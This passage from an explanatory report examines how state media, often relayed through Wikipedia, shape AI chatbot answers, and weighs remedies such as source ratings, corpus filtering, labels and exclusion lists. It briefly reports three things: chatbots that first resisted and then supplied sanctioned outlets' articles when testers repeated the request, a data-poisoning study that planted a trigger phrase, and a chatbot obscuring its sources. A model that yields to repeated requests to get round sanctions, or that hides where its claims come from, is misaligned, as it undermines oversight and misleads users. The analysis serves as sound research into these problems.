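Li and colleagues describe this as state media making answers less factual, but the test is partly circular because Wikipedia supplied both the documents and the answer key. If Wikipedia had relied on the Karvanian agency's claim about who controls Tolmesk, a model that retrieved the article and repeated the claim would have been scored as correct, while a model that retrieved an accurate report from the other side would have been scored as wrong. The result shows that retrieved documents change answers, not that Wikipedia is more accurate than state media.

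Another measure in the experiment avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to the same question in different languages. In one setting, the model retrieved only from the state media of the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian brought up Russian outlets. In the other, it retrieved from the state media of every country that claimed the territory. Every model answered more consistently across languages in the second setting, but that setting also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia.

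English-language state media, which governments aim at foreign readers, had an especially strong effect. When models retrieved only one country's English articles, the gap between answers in the controlling country's language and answers in the other claimants' languages grew most. These articles may be more partisan than those for domestic readers, or claims in English may influence models more. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

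Each database in the experiment also held only one kind of source, whereas a commercial chatbot would normally find Wikipedia, newspapers and state media together. The experiment therefore measures how much state media can change an answer once a model has retrieved them, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The sources behind a Wikipedia link

Wikipedia was the most cited site in FDD's audit. Chatbots cited it 556 times, more than twice as often as Al Jazeera, and in answers to 80 percent of the questions. FDD didn't check which sources the cited articles relied on. It argues that Wikipedia reflects state-aligned narratives, but bases this on criticism of the site's editors, including an Anti-Defamation League investigation of articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

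None of the eight audits reports tracing a cited Wikipedia page back to the page's sources. NPR identified state media by matching web addresses against several databases, including State Media Monitor's. That method would find a direct link to the Karvanian agency but would miss a link to the Wikipedia article that relies on it. ISD's analysts caught the RT article on the Azerbaijani site because they checked more than the web address.

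FDD's public data would be a good starting point. For each link to Wikipedia, a researcher could find the sentence the answer drew on in the version of the article that was online at the time, check whether its footnote cites a state outlet, and, if the sentence names the outlet, record whether the chatbot did too.

If 5 percent of the 556 citations led to a sentence that relied on a state outlet, the researcher would find about 28 such citations. The standard error would be about 1 percentage point if the citations were independent, and larger if many of them led to the same few articles. The researcher would be unable to classify some answers because the chatbot had combined several sentences or linked to an article it hadn't used.

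## Remedies and what they cost

The earliest place to fix the Tolmesk sentence is Wikipedia, because the wording there passes into training datasets, copies on other websites and live search results. Later in the process, developers can change what they train on, and chatbot companies can change what their products retrieve and how they present it. Few of these remedies have published tests, so the case for most of them rests on arithmetic and argument.

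### Shared ratings and flagging bots

Editors of each Wikipedia language edition rate sources separately, so an outlet that English editors have deprecated can remain an ordinary source in the Persian edition. Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that the editions develop and share one list. In 2023, 5.7 percent of articles in the Russian edition cited a domain on the Russian list, while 11.6 percent cited one on the English list. Adding the English ratings to the Russian list would at least double the share of Russian articles with a rated source.

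The English list covered few local outlets, however. It included only 15 percent of the 60 domains on the Russian list and 17.5 percent of the 211 on the Chinese list. That left about 225 domains that Russian or Chinese editors had rated and English editors hadn't, including the news pages of the Russian portal Rambler.

Editors of different language editions would also have to agree on which sources to trust. Chinese Wikipedia often cites the tabloid Huanqiu, which English editors consider untrustworthy, and Baigutanova and colleagues expect such differences to make coordination hard. They mention outside ratings as an alternative, since research has found that experts largely agree about news sites. But experts can share a cultural bias. A milder option would be for each edition to display the others' ratings as a warning and let local editors decide, so that an editor on Persian Wikipedia,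 for example, could see why English editors rejected Tasnim.

A bot could compare every footnote with a list of state-controlled outlets and tag the matches. The bot would be easy to write, but someone would have to act on the tags. If a volunteer spent two minutes on each of the 17,557 English links to Iranian outlets that The Jerusalem Post counted, the review would take about 585 hours, much of it spent on football results and film casts. The bot could save time by starting with articles on wars and protests, and with sentences that have no other source. It would still miss a state agency's story republished on another site, and editors might assume that an untagged source was fine.

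### Naming the outlet in the sentence

Wikipedia's editors could require that any sentence sourced only to a state-controlled outlet name the outlet in its text. Unlike a rating or a tag, the name would then remain after the article is cleaned for use as training text.

Applying the rule everywhere would produce sentences like "According to the state agency, the home team won 2–0", which suggest doubt where there is none. Limiting it to contested claims would fix that but could miss Tolmesk, because nobody contests a claim that only one agency has reported. It would be better to apply the rule when the government has a motive to mislead, which is the test English Wikipedia editors already use for Xinhua. The rule would then cover casualties in a government's own war.

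Attribution identifies who made a claim but doesn't help readers decide whether to believe it. If hospital records list eleven dead, the article has to include that figure alongside the attributed claim.

### Removing state domains from a corpus

DFRLab argues for filtering before training, because a chatbot company can block a bad website from live search at any time but can't easily remove its claims from a finished model. It thinks smaller companies and developers of open models need this most, since they rely more on public crawls and filter them less.

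DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that a small amount of text can do harm. In the study, 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a claim about the world as fact is a different task, so the study is of little use for estimating how many state media articles a developer could safely leave in the training data.

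The filter is a simple program that compares each page's web address with a list of state outlets and deletes the matches. In English the loss would be small, because controlled outlets supplied only 0.18 percent of the pages in FineWeb's latest crawl. But the developer might be surprised by which pages it deleted. A filter based on the labels Li and colleagues used would delete about 9.2 million of the 15.7 million American state media pages in English, compared with 8.3 million Russian ones. It would also delete more pages from Singapore (4.6 million), South Africa (3.8 million) and Qatar (3.6 million) than from China (2.4 million).

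The loss is much larger in languages with little text online. In Uyghur, state media pages make up 17.8 percent of the corpus, and controlled outlets supply 58.5 percent of those pages. Removing the controlled outlets would therefore take out about a tenth of the corpus, or roughly 17,300 of 166,000 pages. A cautious developer who also removed the unrated state media pages would lose nearly 18 percent.

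The table gives the same calculation for other languages.

| Language | Pages lost by removing controlled outlets | Pages lost by removing all state media |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4% | 17.8% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Kazakh | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Amharic | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Pashto | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Hausa | 0.2% | 7.0% |

Almost none of the state media pages in Hausa come from state-controlled outlets, so a filter that removed all state media would mostly delete pages from independent broadcasters.

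These percentages probably understate the loss, because a news report contains more facts and better prose than an average web page. A developer could repeat the remaining Uyghur pages to restore the volume, but this would add no new information.

Removing outlets classed as state-controlled could also remove criticism of a government, because they include Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster known for its reporting on Xinjiang. A developer who removed these outlets to protect Uyghur speakers from Chinese propaganda could lose some of the reporting that contradicts it.

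### The sentence a domain filter leaves behind

In the earlier example, a corpus repeats the Tolmesk claim 31 times. One is the agency's own report, three are reprints on other sites, and the other 27 come from Wikipedia's article, copies of it, and questions written from it. A filter that blocks the agency's domain removes only the agency's own report. A filter that also searches for the agency's wording could remove the three reprints.

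The remaining 27 state the claim as plain fact on domains that are not on any list of state media. The four deleted texts were the most likely to carry the agency's name in a dateline. A domain filter can therefore make laundering more complete, because the model still learns that no civilians died but has fewer chances to learn that the claim came from the agency.

A developer could use Wikimedia Enterprise's newer dataset to find the English and French sentences whose only sources are state outlets, and delete or reword them. The developer would have to deal with copies on other websites separately.

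### Less weight, or a label in the text

Instead of deleting state media pages, a developer can use them less often. If controlled outlets supply a share c of the corpus and the developer multiplies their weight by w, their new share is

w × c / (w × c + 1 − c).

For Uyghur, where c is 0.104, halving the weight reduces the share to 5.5 percent, and quartering it reduces the share to 2.8 percent.

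Giving state media less weight in the training data would reduce their general influence, but whether any single fact stays in would depend on chance. If the developer halves the weight by keeping a random half of the pages, the only report on Tolmesk has a 50% chance of being kept.

Reducing the weight of all state-controlled outlets equally also preserves any imbalance between governments. Li and colleagues found 215,984 English-language articles from controlled outlets in Russia and 4,066 from those in Ukraine, a ratio of about 53 to 1. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in these articles contained only facts from the Russian side. Halving the weight of both countries' outlets would not change the ratio.

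Labels would keep the information and add its origin. A developer could put "Karvanian State Agency, state-controlled" before each of the agency's articles, much as metadata conditioning puts a web address before a page. For Wikipedia, a program could restore the outlet's name to sentences whose only source is that outlet. If each name added eight tokens, rewording one sentence for each of English Wikipedia's 17,557 links to Iranian outlets would add about 140,000 tokens. That is less than 0.005 percent of the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, whereas source-aware training lengthened its text by about 80 percent.

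The experiment is attractive because of its low cost, but nobody has shown that a model trained on such labels would repeat them in its answers. The program could also attribute a sentence to the wrong outlet if a footnote supported only half of it. And if an outlet's rating changes, the old label stays in the training text until the developer trains another model. Articles from Voice of America would have been labeled "independent" in a 2024 corpus and "state-controlled" a year later.

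### Labels and ranking in live search

FDD wants AI companies to label state-aligned sources in chatbots' citations and to rank them lower, especially when independent sources exist. A label would help a student whose chatbot cited a state news agency's report directly. If the chatbot instead cited a Wikipedia article that repeated the agency's claim, the student would see no label.

Cleaning training data removes Wikipedia's footnotes, but a chatbot with live search can still read them in the online article. Before using a sentence, it could check whether the cited outlet is on a list of state-controlled media and, if so, add a note such as "Wikipedia's only source for this is the Karvanian state agency". This check would take time, and it would fail if an editor had replaced the citation to the agency with one to a newspaper that copied the claim from Wikipedia.

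Ranking state outlets lower also fails to catch their claims when Wikipedia repeats them. Suppose a search tool scores a state agency's report at 0.90 for relevance, a Wikipedia article that repeats the agency's claim at 0.80, and a foreign newspaper's story about the hospital records at 0.60. If the company halves the scores of state outlets, the agency's report falls to 0.45, which leaves the Wikipedia article first and the newspaper story second.

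When the agency is the only source, ranking it lower still leaves it at the top, where a label can warn the reader, while excluding it removes it altogether. Both remedies also depend on AI systems having better sources to retrieve. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. Paying those publishers for access might improve answers about well-covered conflicts as much as demoting state-controlled media would, but it wouldn't help with a battle that none of those publishers covered.

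### GDI's test of an exclusion list

GDI tested a 191-site exclusion list on Claude Sonnet 5, using questions on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on the listed sites. With it, one of the 34 matching answers did.

The list made no detectable difference to whether the answers agreed with the claims. Of the 34 answers in each condition, 10 agreed in one and 13 in the other, which GDI considers too few to show a difference. Treated as separate samples, the two sets differ by about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. A test of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 32 points, so it could easily miss a list that cut agreement by a third. Detecting a 10-point change would take around 340 answers in each condition, which the automated system that Greene and Shapiro built could easily produce.

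A list would probably change a model's sources more than its answers, because other sites may carry the same claims and the model may have learned some of them in training. The list can also remove a useful warning sign. Claude was cautious about Volnoye, for example, because every report it found came from Russian state media. If the list had hidden those reports but left a local website that repeated them, Claude would have had less reason for caution.

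GDI calls exclusion a partial solution. It doesn't object to a chatbot using a state-aligned or even a sanctioned site if the answer names the source and puts the claim in context. When no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim, GDI wants that stated in the answer.

A list also needs constant updating. *Catch Me If EU Can*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describes how RT and Sputnik evade European blocks by putting identical copies of their websites on new domains. RT's German service also has mirror channels on Telegram, and it used one of them to mock the blocks.

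The opposite approach is to list the outlets to trust. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), Ukrainian civil society groups publish "white lists" of accurate media, while government bodies list outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin. A mirror site can't get onto a white list just by changing its address. But a chatbot restricted to such a list could retrieve nothing about Tolmesk unless an approved outlet had covered it, and the restriction would exclude the resident's blog as well as the state agency.

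### Who decides what counts as state media

FDD wants each AI company to build its own index of state-aligned outlets, with help from regional experts. The criteria would include government ownership, editorial independence and press freedom in the outlet's home country. FDD considers general ratings of media bias subjective but thinks state alignment is "far more straightforward" to determine.

FDD's own study suggests otherwise. Its experts had to assess every source by hand, and they classed Al Mayadeen as state-aligned because of its links to Hezbollah, a Lebanese party and armed group rather than a government. The press freedom criterion is also risky, since it could count against an independent newspaper in a country where the government censors the press. FDD also describes the indexes as proprietary, so an outlet might never learn why a company had demoted it. With Wikipedia, it could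 find the reason in the public ratings. Publishing the indexes would solve much of that problem.

FDD also wants the US government to use its purchasing power. Under an executive order from July 2025, federal agencies must avoid models that favour "ideological dogmas", and a December memo from the Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask for features that make a model cite its sources. FDD would go further by requiring vendors to show that their citation systems put accuracy and objectivity ahead of search ranking and publication volume, and to test whether those systems favour state-aligned media over independent journalism.

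A requirement like this could produce useful citation data that companies now keep private. It would also give a government influence over which outlets count as state media, including its own outlets. A company seeking a federal contract might hesitate to label Voice of America as state-controlled.

Members of Congress have put pressure on Wikipedia too. In August 2025, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, sent the head of the Wikimedia Foundation a letter of demands. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) describes their inquiry as an attempt to expose editors' identities. It argues that under the First Amendment, Congress has no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions.

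Knowing who editors are could help investigators find covert state editing. But an editor who removes Iranian or Russian state sources may have relatives in those countries who could be put at risk. If such editors quit to avoid being identified, the process that keeps those sources out would be weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation, which acknowledged shortcomings in its human rights checks after the complaints about the Persian edition, can pay for better tools and investigations. But volunteers rate the sources, so a promise from the foundation wouldn't by itself change how an article cites Fars.

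The European Union has gone furthest, by making it illegal to distribute some outlets' content. In May 2024 the European Commission clarified that its sanctions also forbid making this content available to EU audiences through search engines, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. Its list of sanctioned media from July 2024 has 18 entries, including RT, Sputnik, RIA Novosti and Izvestia, but not TASS. A company could comply fully with the sanctions and still show users the same Defence Ministry statement from TASS.

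On 31 August 2026, the EU also made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the stricter rules of its Digital Services Act. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, which includes assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and to public security. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational part. On that reading, the designation would cover a link to RT but not an answer about Tolmesk that came from the model's weights.

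Reporters Without Borders wants the European Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is breaking its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks, and to start infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) quotes Vincent Berthier, who leads the group's technology work, as saying the sanctions "are failing to achieve their objective".

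Strictly excluding state media makes it harder for people to find out what a government says. A student who asks how Russia justifies its invasion needs the Kremlin's words, and Wikipedia's editors still accept TASS for that purpose. Independent outlets report the main speeches but not every ministry statement, and they may not quote enough for a reader to judge the wording. In Li and colleagues' corpus, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. A model trained or run without either group of outlets would have less direct evidence of how the two governments describe the dispute.

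For most users, a clear label and a lower rank seem better than a ban. Excluding sites like those in the Pravda network is easier to justify, because they publish little that the original outlets don't and hide where their content came from.

### What developers have disclosed and changed

Companies have said more about monitoring than about their data. After Demos found chatbots citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had teams working to disrupt suspected covert influence operations. Mistral said it was investing continuously in detection and prevention. A person familiar with Anthropic described a threat intelligence team and said Claude was designed to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source might have an agenda. Google and xAI had not replied by publication. When Reporters Without Borders published its findings, OpenAI said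 it would "look more closely" at them.

In these replies, no company said whether it removes state outlets from its training data, ranks them lower in search, or keeps a list of them. OpenAI's public summaries of its training data and Meta's paper on Llama 3 are no more specific about state outlets. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can check which state outlets it includes.

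In November 2025, according to FDD, Google made numbered citations mandatory in Gemini's Deep Research mode and made sources easier to see and check. Claude's sources had become harder to check that October, when it switched from citing pages to mentioning "training data" for some prompts. In the 2026 tests, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe at first resisted requests for articles from sanctioned Russian outlets, but complied when the testers repeated them.

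Companies may also be seeking closer ties with some of the outlets FDD wants them to demote. FDD reports that Google and Al Jazeera were openly discussing a partnership on AI and journalism in November 2025.
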